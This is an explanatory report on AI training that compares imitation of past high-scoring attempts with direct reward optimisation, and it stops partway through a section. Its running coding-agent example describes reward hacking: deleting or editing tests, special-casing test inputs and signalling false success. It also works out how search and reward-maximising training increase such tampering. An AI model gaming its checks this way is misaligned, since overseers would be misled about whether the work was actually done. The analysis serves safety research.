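# Imitation of past high-scoring behaviour versus direct optimisation in AI training

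## What is the difference between imitating past successes and optimising directly?

Imitation and direct optimisation are two ways of making an AI system good at a task. In imitation, engineers collect records of behaviour, often keep only those that scored well, and train a system to behave the same way. In direct optimisation, they either train the system by adjusting it to raise its score, or build it to compare possible plans while it works and carry out the one with the highest predicted score. Most large AI systems combine these methods.

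The choice matters for AI safety because a score is usually an imperfect measure of what people want. Some researchers argue that a system that imitates behaviour that scored well in the past is less likely to exploit flaws in the score than one that searches for the highest possible score. Critics reply that most behaviour worth copying comes from people or programs pursuing goals, and that a good enough copy will pursue goals too.

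### A coding agent and its tests

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. A user gives it a program with a bug and a description of the bug, and the agent works step by step until it returns a repaired version. An automatic test suite then runs the repaired program and checks its outputs. The attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so no person has to judge the results. Developers can produce many training tasks like this by collecting old bugs and their fixes from public code repositories, as Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026).

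The agent can get its 1 by writing a correct program, but there are other ways. Gui's list of known tricks includes changing or deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs and treats them specially, and stopping the run early with a signal that reports success. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on scoring coding agents, adds a case that is harder to classify, in which the agent looks up the original programmers' fix. The resulting program may be good, but the score is still a misleading measure of whether the agent can repair programs.

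Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from scores, has names for the parts of this example. The *situation*, or state, is the information the agent has at a given step, such as the task description and the files it has opened. An *action* is what it does next. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that when the agent is a language model, the model is the policy, the situation is the text so far, and each action is one more token (a word or piece of a word). A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt. The score at a single step is the *reward*, and the total over a trajectory is the *return*. Our coding agent gets no reward until the tests run at the end, so its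 return is the test result.

### What the training signal rewards

The simplest way to train a policy is *behavioural cloning*. It needs a record of situations and of the actions that some expert took in them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a reduction to supervised learning, in which the situations are the inputs and the actions are the labels to predict. Training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to make this quantity small:

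$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)]$$

Here D is the record, s is a situation in it, a is the action that followed, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. The quantity shrinks as the policy puts more probability on the recorded actions. The formula contains no score. Instead, the method assumes that the expert acted optimally, an assumption that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states explicitly. With language models, the procedure is usually called supervised fine-tuning.

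The formula contains no score, so it doesn't measure how bad a mistake is. Amos (2022) points out in *Tutorial on amortized optimization* that when training minimises the distance between a prediction and a known solution, two predictions at the same distance get the same loss, even if one is far worse by the standard that made the solution good. Likewise, a cloned coding agent gets the same penalty for putting 1% of its probability on a badly worded comment as for putting it on a command to delete the test folder.

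*Imitation of past successes* is behavioural cloning on a record selected by score. In the simplest version, the agent attempts each task many times, and engineers discard the attempts that failed the tests and train the agent to imitate the rest. The score determines only which attempts enter the record. The training signal is still how closely the agent matches those attempts, so one that passed by deleting a test counts as much as one that passed honestly.

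*Reward-maximising training* puts the score inside the formula. The aim is now to make this quantity large:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\,[R(\tau)]$$

The symbol τ stands for a trajectory and R(τ) for its return, so J is the average score of the policy's own attempts. Policy-gradient methods, which Murphy surveys in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), increase J in small steps. The agent makes a batch of attempts, and the tests score them. Training then makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more probable and those in worse-than-average attempts less probable, and the updated policy produces the next batch. Because the data change with the policy, unlike the fixed record used in basic cloning, training can reach behaviour that was very rare at the start.

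### What the system computes when it acts

None of this settles what happens at the moment of acting. A policy network can simply react: the situation goes in, probabilities come out, and the system picks an action from them. It makes no explicit comparison of outcomes. The alternative is *run-time search*, in which the system generates candidate actions or whole plans, predicts how each would turn out and carries out the best. In symbols it chooses

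$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\, Q(s,a)$$

where Q(s, a) is the total score it predicts from taking action a in situation s and carrying on from there. A chess program that uses tree search works in this way, by following possible moves and replies several turns deep before it plays. The simplest version for a language model is *best-of-N* sampling: generate N answers, score them all and return the top one.

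A system's training method does not reliably determine whether it plans or acts out of habit, though people often assume that training on scores must produce the first and imitation the second.

| Method | What the training signal rewards | What the system computes when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Resembling the record | A learned reaction |
| Imitation of past successes | Resembling the high-scoring part of the record | A learned reaction |
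| Policy gradients | Scoring high | A learned reaction |
| Tree search with known rules | Nothing; it can work without training | A search over plans |
| Best-of-N on a cloned policy | Resembling the record | A small search over N finished answers |
| Today's language models | Resemblance at first, then usually score | Mostly a learned reaction, token by token, sometimes with search added |

The right-hand column describes the procedure that engineers build around a network. A network may also carry out something like a search internally, even if it was trained by imitation. Such a network is called a *learned planner*, or mesa-optimiser.

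Language models fall into more than one cell of the table because developers train them in stages. Murphy describes the first stage, pre-training on a large body of web text, as behavioural cloning. The experts being imitated are the people who wrote the text, whether or not they wrote well. Supervised fine-tuning on chosen demonstrations usually follows. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the methods developers have used after that to improve reasoning. Some developers train the model repeatedly on its own good answers, which is imitation of past successes. Others use reinforcement learning, with a score from either a model of human preferences or an automatic check such as a test suite. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks has become the dominant method for reasoning.

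Imitation comes before reinforcement learning for practical reasons. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent needed a round of imitation before it produced anything well-formed enough for reinforcement learning to grade.

A finished coding agent may therefore have been trained to imitate human programmers, to imitate its own best attempts and to maximise reward, and its developers may also use best-of-N sampling when they run it. An argument about one of these methods may not apply to the others. For example, human programmers seldom delete a test suite to make a program look correct, so an agent that imitated them faithfully would seldom do so either. But an agent that imitated its own passing attempts would also copy any tampering that went undetected.

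### Direct and amortised optimisation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has proposed the terms *direct* and *amortised* optimiser for two kinds of system. A direct optimiser searches in each new situation for the option that does best on some objective. Tree search is the standard example. An amortised optimiser has learned a function from situations to responses, which it applies to each new situation.

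The word "amortised" comes from spreading a cost over time. Finding good solutions and training a network on them takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little. In Amos's example of a small image-modelling network, solving a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems from scratch took 8 seconds, while a trained network reached solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. The drawback is that training requires a lot of data. To play chess well, a tree-search program needs only the rules and a great deal of computation, while a network that picks moves without searching has to learn from a very large number of games.

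Many systems both imitate past successes and optimise directly. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, used one network to suggest promising moves and another to judge positions, and chose its move by tree search. People also seem to mix the two, reacting in familiar situations and planning in hard new ones.

Millidge compares what the two kinds of optimiser would do with unlimited computation. A direct optimiser would find the best possible solution by the standard of its objective. An amortised optimiser would become a perfect model of its training data, giving each response the probability that the data support, and more computation only brings it closer to that match. Millidge concludes that amortised systems should be more predictable.

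Suppose the coding agent makes 100 attempts at one task. It writes a correct program in 40, edits the tests in 4, and fails without tampering in the other 56. Suppose also that one unreliable test rejects a correct program one time in ten. Then 36 of the correct programs pass, and so do all 4 attempts that edited the tests.

- A perfect imitator of the whole record tampers 4% of the time.
- A perfect imitator of the 40 passing attempts tampers 10% of the time.
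- A direct optimiser compares expected scores, finds 0.9 for a correct program and 1 for editing the tests, and tampers every time.

Policy gradients are harder to classify. They are amortised in Millidge's sense, because the finished policy reacts without searching. But the maximum of J in this example is 1, and the policy that reaches it always edits the tests. If training reaches that maximum, the policy behaves like the direct optimiser and nothing like the original record. In a sense it still reproduces the distribution it was trained on, as amortised systems are said to do, but the policy has been producing that distribution itself, and the score has been reshaping it at every round.

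"Imitation versus reinforcement learning" therefore contrasts training signals, while "amortised versus direct" contrasts ways of acting. Amos's tutorial divides amortised methods by how they learn. Behavioural cloning is amortisation by regression, in which the network learns to match known solutions. Actor-critic methods, a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that train a policy against a learned estimate of its future score, are mostly amortisation by objective, in which the network learns from how well its own answers score and is never given correct ones. Murphy connects best-of-N, which spends computation on every request to get high-scoring answers from an existing model, with reinforcement learning, which can do this optimisation in advance by training the model to give such answers at the first try. Both optimise the same score, but at different times, so a safety argument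 that rests on the absence of run-time search does not by itself cover a policy shaped by reward-maximising training.

### Why it matters how hard a system pursues its score

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) define reward hacking as exploiting a badly specified objective to get a high reward without meeting the intended goal. Murphy links the problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The test suite in the invented example was a decent measure of the recorded attempts, since 36 of the 40 that passed were correct, but it becomes a bad one when training optimises directly for passing it.

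Best-of-N sampling shows how optimisation pressure can increase gradually. Suppose the imitator that tampers with the tests 4% of the time produces N candidates, and the system chooses the one with the highest expected score. Editing the tests has a higher expected score than writing a correct program, so the system will choose to tamper whenever at least one candidate does. The chance of that is 1 − 0.96^N, which is 4% with one candidate, about 34% with ten, and 98% with a hundred. The policy and the score stay the same, and only the number of candidates the system compares before acting changes.

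Imitation does not make a faulty score harmless either, if that score was used to select the examples. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a case that OpenAI disclosed. An OpenAI scoring model gave higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and models trained to maximise the score learned to mention them. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on those models' outputs, which passed the habit on through imitation, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively.

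Current systems cheat at very different rates. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports December 2026 results from the AI safety company Gray Swan, which ran agents through 25 scenarios with repeated trials. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra engaged in reward hacking in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The gap suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. The test cannot show whether imitation or reward-maximising training caused the difference, because it compares finished products, each trained with its own mixture of the two.

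## How is a system trained to imitate its best past attempts?

Every method in this section starts with a record of scored attempts and trains a policy to predict the actions in it. The methods differ in whether the score determines which attempts the policy copies, how much each attempt counts, or what input the network receives alongside the situation. Researchers first developed these methods for robots and games. Developers of language models now use some of them in a loop, repeatedly training a model on its own newly scored attempts.

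Suppose the coding agent's score is now the number of tests it passes out of ten. The record holds three attempts at one task, which pass 10, 7 and 2 tests.

### Filtered cloning

Filtered cloning, the simplest way to imitate past successes, copies only the attempts that score above a cut-off. In the example, this might leave only the attempt that passed all ten tests. The user of the trained policy does not need to specify a score.

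The hard part is choosing the cut-off, because a stricter one leaves better examples but fewer of them. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tested cloning the top 10%, 25%, 40% or 100% of several records. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the record was the practice history of a partly trained agent, which included many poor attempts. Cloning all of it scored 27.6 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while cloning the top 10% scored 70.6. For the Atari game Breakout, the record was only 1% of a much larger history. Cloning all of that 1% scored 138.9 on a scale where a professional player scores 100, while cloning the top 10% of it scored only 28.5. Engineers can't tell the best cut-off from the record alone, so they have to run each finished policy and compare the scores.

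### Reward-weighted regression

Filtering throws away the attempt that passed seven tests, even though much of it may be good. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, kept every attempt and gave the better ones more weight. They were training robot arms to find the motor commands that produce a given hand movement. An arm with many joints can make the same movement in many ways, so they gave each command a penalty that grew with its distance from a default command. Each round of training then solved

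$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i w_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\beta c_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta c_j}}$$

Here c is the penalty on an attempt, w is its share of the total weight, and β sets how steeply the weight falls as the penalty grows. The formula is the cloning objective with a weight on each example. If the penalty is the number of failed tests and β is 0.5, the three coding attempts get 81%, 18% and 1% of the weight. With β at 0, the system clones the whole record equally, and with a very large β it clones only the best attempt.

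After each round of training, Peters and Schaal reset β to one divided by the weighted average penalty, so the weighting became more selective as the attempts improved. The arm then tried new commands with some random variation before the next round. In simulation, an arm with three joints learned commands almost identical to the mathematically optimal ones in about two hours of practice. An arm with seven joints practised for about six hours and followed its paths almost as accurately, although its commands were further from the optimum. The update is derived from a lower bound on the expected reward, so this kind of imitation is mathematically linked to reward-maximising training.

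### Return conditioning

A third approach uses the score as an input. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) set out the principles, and *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned them into a working algorithm. An upside-down system takes a desired return as input and predicts the action, the reverse of many reinforcement-learning systems, which take an action as input and predict the return that will follow.

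The idea depends on reading the record in hindsight. The coding attempt that passed two tests is a poor example of how to repair the program, but it is a perfect example of how to pass exactly two tests. Every past attempt therefore shows the right way to carry out some command. Srivastava and colleagues used commands of the form "get a return of d in the next h steps". With a small enough set of situations, the policy could come from counting:

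$$B(a \mid s, d, h) = \frac{N(a, s, d, h)}{N(s, d, h)}$$

The denominator counts the recorded stretches that start in situation s, last h steps and earn d in total. The numerator counts how many of these begin with action a. In one toy example, action A earns 2 points but leads to a step that loses 1, while action B earns 1 point and ends the episode. A command for 2 points in one step produces A, 1 point in one step produces B, and 1 point in two steps produces A.

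Real records rarely contain the exact combination a user wants, so a neural network replaces the counting. The algorithm makes a training example by picking a random moment in a recorded episode, adding up the rewards from there to the end and counting the remaining steps. The network receives the situation at that moment and these two numbers, and learns to predict the action the agent took. When the trained system runs, it subtracts the reward it received from the desired return after each step, and one from the number of steps left.

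*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 introduction, gives the simplest rule for choosing the command, which is to ask for the maximum reward. Srivastava and colleagues instead raised the requested return gradually. They began with random behaviour and kept only the best episodes found so far. After each round of training, they asked for a return between the average of the top episodes and one standard deviation above it, and added the results to the record. When they tested the system, they asked only for the average, assuming it could repeat returns it had already achieved. That assumption can fail where luck plays a large part.

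### The Decision Transformer

Chen and colleagues applied the same idea with a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. They wrote each trajectory as a sequence of three repeating items:

$$\hat R_1,\; s_1,\; a_1,\; \hat R_2,\; s_2,\; a_2,\; \hat R_3,\; s_3,\; a_3,\; \ldots$$

Here s and a are the situation and action at each step, and the item with a hat is the *return-to-go*, the total reward from that step to the end of the trajectory. The network is trained much as it would be on text, learning to predict the next action from the sequence so far. Its input was the last 20 steps in most of the robot tasks and the last 30 or 50 in the Atari games.

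At run time, the user sets the first return-to-go to the score they want. The network produces an action, the environment returns a reward and a new situation, and the program subtracts the reward to get the next return-to-go. Chen and colleagues asked for about the highest recorded return in Breakout and Pong, about five times the highest recorded return in two other games, and the return an expert would achieve on most robot tasks.

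In 2021, the Decision Transformer achieved an average score of 74.7 across nine robot datasets, compared with 63.9 for conservative Q-learning, then a leading method for reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset. Its returns rose and fell with the returns requested, and in the game Seaquest it sometimes scored higher than the best episode in its data.

The Decision Transformer compares less favourably with filtered cloning. Over eight robot datasets, cloning the top 10% of attempts averaged 56.7 and the Decision Transformer 56.1, so discarding bad attempts seems to have given most of the benefit when data were plentiful. Labelling the bad attempts and keeping them could help a great deal when data were scarce. In Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, nearly twice the best result from cloning at any cut-off.

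#### Short paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues illustrated the method with a small route-finding problem. They made a random network of 20 points joined by one-way links and recorded 1,000 random walks of ten steps each. Every step cost one point until the walk reached a goal, so the return-to-go was minus the number of steps still needed. A three-step route might appear in the record as

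−3, point 4, go to 9; −2, point 9, go to 15; −1, point 15, go to the goal.

Some of the random walks in the training data reached the goal quickly by luck, and the labels recorded how long each walk took. The data included no deliberate attempts to do so.

The user can't ask for the shortest route without knowing how long it is, so in this experiment the model also learned to predict the return-to-go. From each point, it assigned a probability to each possible route length k, based on the walks in its training data. To favour short routes, the researchers multiplied that probability by (11 − k)¹⁰, which gives three steps about 18,000 times the weight of eight. A short length might still not be selected if the model had given it a probability near zero. The model then chose a move to match the selected length.

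The resulting routes were far shorter than the random walks and close to the shortest possible. Of these routes, 15.8% were not part of any recorded walk, and the model had made them by joining pieces of different walks. The others had appeared in the data, so much of the success came from picking out good stretches of bad attempts. The 10,000 recorded steps also covered the problem easily, since it had only 20 points. The preference for short routes came from the factor the researchers added, while the network had learned which lengths were realistic and which moves went with them.

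### Turning new attempts into training data

A fixed record limits what a system can learn. The online versions of these methods let the system act, score the results and train on them.

Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, first trained a system on a fixed record and then filled a buffer with the record's highest-scoring trajectories. The system then repeatedly attempted the task with a chosen target return, and each new trajectory replaced the oldest one in the buffer. Before storing a trajectory, the program changed the target to the return the system had achieved. If the coding agent is asked for ten passes and manages six, the attempt enters the buffer as an example of how to get six. Zheng and colleagues also had to make the policy random and set a minimum on its average randomness, because the original Decision Transformer collapsed when they used it unchanged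 to collect its own data.

This relabelling is hard to combine with reinforcement learning. PPO and GRPO, two widely used policy-gradient algorithms, weight each attempt by the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one. Relabelling changes the target after the attempt, so the two probabilities are based on different targets. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) reports that this mismatch makes training unstable and worsens performance, and its method omits the relabelling. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) had already used reinforcement-learning algorithms that can learn from data produced by a different policy.

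#### Expert iteration

A system can use search to produce better attempts to imitate, rather than waiting for a lucky one. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this expert iteration and tested it on the board game Hex. In each round, the current network played against itself to produce board positions. A tree search then analysed those positions, using the network to suggest promising moves, and a new network learned to imitate what the search had found. The new network guided the next round's search, making it stronger. Training started with no knowledge of good play, and the final system of network and search beat MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion program.

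Tree search guided by a trained network won 97% of games against the same search without the network, whereas doubling the plain search's computation gave it a win rate of only 56%.

Cloning treats small and large mistakes equally, and Anthony and colleagues also found a way to partly fix this. They trained one network to copy the search's chosen move and another to match the share of simulated games the search had spent on each move. Both predicted the chosen move about equally often, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger because its training penalised it less for confusing two moves of similar quality than for a blunder.

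Expert iteration mixes the report's two main approaches. The network learns entirely by imitation, but the behaviour it imitates comes from a direct optimiser.

#### STaR, ReST and rejection sampling

For language models, the usual method is filtered cloning of the model's own answers, called *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, popularised a version of it in 2022. When the model failed a problem, STaR gave it the correct answer as a hint and prompted it to generate reasoning that led to that answer, so that hard problems could also provide training examples. ReST, a Google DeepMind method from 2023, collected a large batch of answers and then trained the model on it several times, raising the score needed for inclusion each time.

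*Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a paper on agents that answer weather questions, describes one full round in unusual detail. The researchers used two models, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters.

1. **Attempt.** Each model made about 5,700 attempts at questions with checkable answers, writing code and calling weather tools.
2. **Check.** An attempt qualified if it got full marks, used the tool that the question required and gave its answer in the correct format. The smaller model qualified 31.7% of the time on marks and tool use, and the larger one 55%. Attempts in which the model made a coding error and then fixed it could still qualify.
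3. **Choose.** The researchers kept at most two attempts per question. They preferred those with fewer errors, then those with fewer turns, then the shortest.
4. **Train.** Each model went through its own selected attempts three times with the ordinary cloning loss. The researchers updated only a small set of added weights.
5. **Continue.** The improved model can make the next batch of attempts or move on to reinforcement learning.

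The selection rules include criteria besides the score. Requiring the tool call should remove correct answers that the model guessed without looking at any weather data. The preference for short, clean attempts also shapes what the model learns, although the answer checker gives no extra marks for brevity.

The cap of two attempts per question keeps easy questions from dominating the training data. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) instead describes keeping every correct answer. Its method does all the sampling before training starts, so the model learns from a fixed dataset. This takes less compute than a policy-gradient method, which needs fresh attempts throughout training.

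How much a round of rejection sampling helps depends on the model. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers ran one before a stage that trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Skipping that round cut an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 42.8% to 37.1%, but it lowered the score of a 27-billion-parameter model that was already scoring 79% by only 0.8 points.

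### Where imitation fits in a 2026 language model

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report from the chip company NVIDIA, shows how these steps fit together. Nemotron 3.5 Super is an open model with 120 billion parameters that writes code, uses tools and interprets images. NVIDIA built it from the previous Super model, which had been trained on a large body of text.

| Stage | Source of the training examples | Training signal |
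|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining | Text, with a larger Nemotron's predictions for each token | Matching the larger model |
| Mid-training | Mostly code repositories and bug reports with their fixes, plus some agent trajectories | Imitation |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Largely filtered attempts by other models | Imitation of past successes |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own new attempts | Score |
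| Specialist training | New attempts in one area, such as reasoning or agent work | Score |
| Final distillation | The model's own attempts, graded token by token by specialists | Matching the specialists |

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. NVIDIA used it at the start of the process to transfer predictions from the larger model, using a trillion tokens, and again at the end to combine several specialist models into one.

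The fine-tuning stage applied the selection methods described above to the outputs of other companies' models. For one set of video tasks, Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote programs to inspect the video and answer questions about it. NVIDIA kept the 14,169 trajectories, containing 81,366 actions, that ended normally, matched the reference answer and ran the required tools successfully. Another filter removed reasoning shorter than 5,000 tokens, whereas the selection in Zephyrus-R1 favoured shorter reasoning.

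In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model made 16 attempts at each prompt. An attempt at a programming problem scored 1 if it got full credit on its tests and 0 otherwise. After 120 training steps, NVIDIA copied the model and trained the copies as specialists in different areas.

To combine them, the original model wrote new responses, and the specialist for that kind of task assigned a probability to every token. The training signal for a token y in context c was

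$$A = \log \pi_T(y \mid c) - \log \pi_S(y \mid c)$$

where T is the specialist and S the student. If the specialist gives a token twice the probability that the student does, the signal is positive and training makes the token more likely. If it gives half, the signal is negative. On average this reduces the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula contains no task score, but the specialists' probabilities reflect the scores that trained them.

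Other developers follow a similar order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, then distilling more than ten of them into one model. This distillation entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage DeepSeek had used for its previous model. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports the same sequence of fine-tuning, specialist reinforcement learning and distillation.

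Some pipelines use filtered cloning to combine specialist models into one. *MintAct* (2026) describes an agent that operates phones, computers and websites. Its developers trained a specialist for each area by reinforcement learning, had it attempt tasks, and used another model to select the successful attempts. They then fine-tuned a single model on the selected attempts, including about 37,800 from phones and 21,000 from desktop computers. As *What Broke & Why* recounts, the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from 2025, fine-tuned it on a small set of examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on the best outputs of the resulting model, and then applied reinforcement learning again.

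The choice between these methods could affect whether the student model learns to cheat. If a specialist coding model has learned to edit tests, token-by-token distillation will tend to pass this behaviour on, because it trains the student to match the specialist's token probabilities. Selecting whole attempts lets developers first remove those that tamper with tests, if their checks can detect the tampering.

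Distillation and fine-tuning also pass behaviour from one company's models to another's. Moonshot finished training Kimi K3 by distilling nine specialist models into it, each trained by reinforcement learning, according to *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's notes on the company's technical report. NVIDIA then used Kimi K3 to write mathematics and science solutions for Nemotron's fine-tuning stage. Nemotron therefore imitated the products of reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning began.

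## When does repeated imitation become optimisation?

Training a model on its own best answers is a form of imitation. One round often changes the policy only a little, but enough rounds can lead to the behaviour that direct reward maximisation favours, including any tampering that scores well.

### The two training signals

Suppose again that an attempt by the coding agent scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Reward-maximising training raises the expected score J. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) gives the policy gradient, the direction in which training should change the network's weights, as

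$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\,[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)]$$

The last factor is the direction that makes attempt τ more probable, so each attempt pulls the policy towards itself with a strength equal to its score. Cloning on successes changes the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D^+}\,[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)]$$

where D⁺ is the record of attempts that passed. Failed attempts score 0, so they drop out of the policy gradient as well, and both formulas average the same pull over passing attempts. The policy gradient takes those attempts from the current policy, while cloning takes them from a record.

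At the start of a round, the current policy has just produced the record of attempts, so cloning the successes and directly optimising the pass rate push the policy in the same direction. Russo (2026) proved this in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, with the cloning gradient larger by a factor of one over the pass rate. REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient algorithm, therefore amounts to cloning successes with a new record after every step. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the equivalence to attempts from an altered version of the policy, if training does not correct for the alteration. The equivalence covers only the plainest form of REINFORCE, without the usual additions that stabilise training.

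### A lower bound on the expected score

After the first step, the policy starts to move away from the recorded behaviour, and the imitation update no longer points in the same direction as the gradient of the expected score. Qin and Springenberg (2025) showed in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that cloning still raises a lower bound on the expected score.

Let π₀ be the policy that made the record and c its pass rate. The expected score of the new policy can be written as an average over the old policy's attempts, if each attempt gets the weight u(τ) = π_θ(τ)/π₀(τ):

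$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\,[u(\tau)\,R(\tau)]$$

This assumes that the old policy could have produced anything the new one does. If it could not, J is at least as large as the right-hand side. For every positive number u, it is true that u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, derive the bound from this inequality. Substituting it gives

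$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\,[R(\tau)(1+\log u(\tau))] \;=\; c\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D^+}[\log \pi_\theta(\tau)] + \text{constant}$$

The constant depends only on the old policy. The other term is the cloning objective multiplied by the pass rate, so making the recorded successes more likely raises the bound.

The bound equals the expected score when the policy is unchanged, but it can become very loose once the policy changes. Suppose a problem has four correct answers, and the original policy gives each of them 10% of the time and a wrong answer the other 60%.

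| Policy | Probability of each correct answer | Expected score | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Perfect clone of the successes | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Specialist | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.00 | −0.06 |

The specialist is always right, but its bound is lower than that of the original policy, which is usually wrong. This is because the logarithm heavily penalises a policy for dropping any answer that succeeded in the past. Once the bound is loose, a higher bound no longer guarantees a higher score, and a policy's score can rise while its bound falls. Cloning therefore preserves the variety in the successful record, including any rare tampering that passed, even though the clone and the specialist have the same expected score.

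Qin and Springenberg tightened the bound by giving the examples different weights during training. The resulting method still resembles fine-tuning, and a model trained with it scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

### How far one round can move the policy

Russo also worked out what a full round achieves when the clone matches the successes perfectly. To a first approximation, it gives the largest possible improvement in the pass rate within a certain distance of the old policy. The measure of distance is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

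$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi_0(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}-1\right)^2$$

This limits how much probability the new policy can move to actions that the old policy rarely took. Suppose the old policy tampers with the tests in 0.1% of attempts. A new policy within a χ² divergence of 0.5 can tamper in at most 2.3% of attempts, while one within a KL divergence of 0.5 can tamper in up to about 13%.

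The permitted distance depends on how much the chance of success varies among the actions the policy already takes, and nobody chooses it directly. In Russo's example, a policy chooses equally often between two actions, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A round of cloning raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. Perfect cloning of successes can never lower the success rate, but it may hardly change the policy.

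### Stored attempts and failed attempts

REINFORCE replaces its data after every training step, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning may train for thousands of steps on one batch. In *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed an algorithm that covers the continuous range from one to the other. It repeatedly collects attempts, weights each by its score and takes S training steps. The algorithm is REINFORCE when S = 1 and resembles STaR and ReST when S is large, in which case each round pulls the policy towards a copy of the old policy reweighted by score.

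Wang and colleagues proved that, for a single choice among a fixed set of options, the algorithm eventually finds the best option whatever the value of S, as long as it keeps collecting new attempts. They assumed positive average scores, a small enough learning rate and a starting policy that gives every option some probability.

Training on stored attempts can make it easier to find a rare, high-scoring option sooner. REINFORCE mostly strengthens options that are already common and fairly good. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this can make the best option even rarer. Reweighting by score multiplies the best option's probability by more than any other's. In one simulation, the best option scored 1 and the next best 0.7. REINFORCE stayed near 0.7 for a long time, while the version that collected new attempts only every 512 steps steadily approached 1.

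For the coding agent, tampering could be the rare option with the highest score, in which case training in long rounds might reach it sooner than REINFORCE would. But the analysis assumes unlimited attempts. In a real batch of 1,000 attempts, a behaviour with a probability of 0.1% has about a 37% chance of not appearing.

The methods also differ in how they treat failures. Policy-gradient algorithms usually make failures less likely by subtracting a *baseline*, such as the average score, from every score. The baseline only reduces noise when the attempts are fresh, leaving the average direction of training the same, but it changes what training rewards when the attempts are stored.

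Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* why training on a fixed record of attempts can ruin a model. If successes count as +1 and failures as −1, training can raise the objective without limit by driving the probability of one recorded failure towards zero. This effect fades when the model trains on fresh attempts, because a failure that has become improbable rarely recurs.

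Cloning avoids this problem by discarding the failures. However, hard problems may yield few successes to learn from, and the policy stays closer to its recorded attempts, so it improves less before it needs new ones. Le Roux and colleagues instead cloned the successes at full weight and gave each failure less weight as the policy became less likely to repeat it. With this method and carefully selected data, they trained 8-billion-parameter models to match a 70-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems.

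### Three ways to ask for a high score

When a score can take more than two values, developers also have to decide how to favour the higher ones. Suppose that the score is the number of tests passed out of ten, that every honest attempt passes five, and that the 0.1% of attempts that tamper pass all ten.

With a **fixed target**, developers keep only the attempts that achieved one particular score, or ask a return-conditioned policy for that score. The agent never tampers if they ask for 5, but always does if they ask for 10. A modest target also stops the process from escalating, because further rounds change nothing once every attempt achieves the target.

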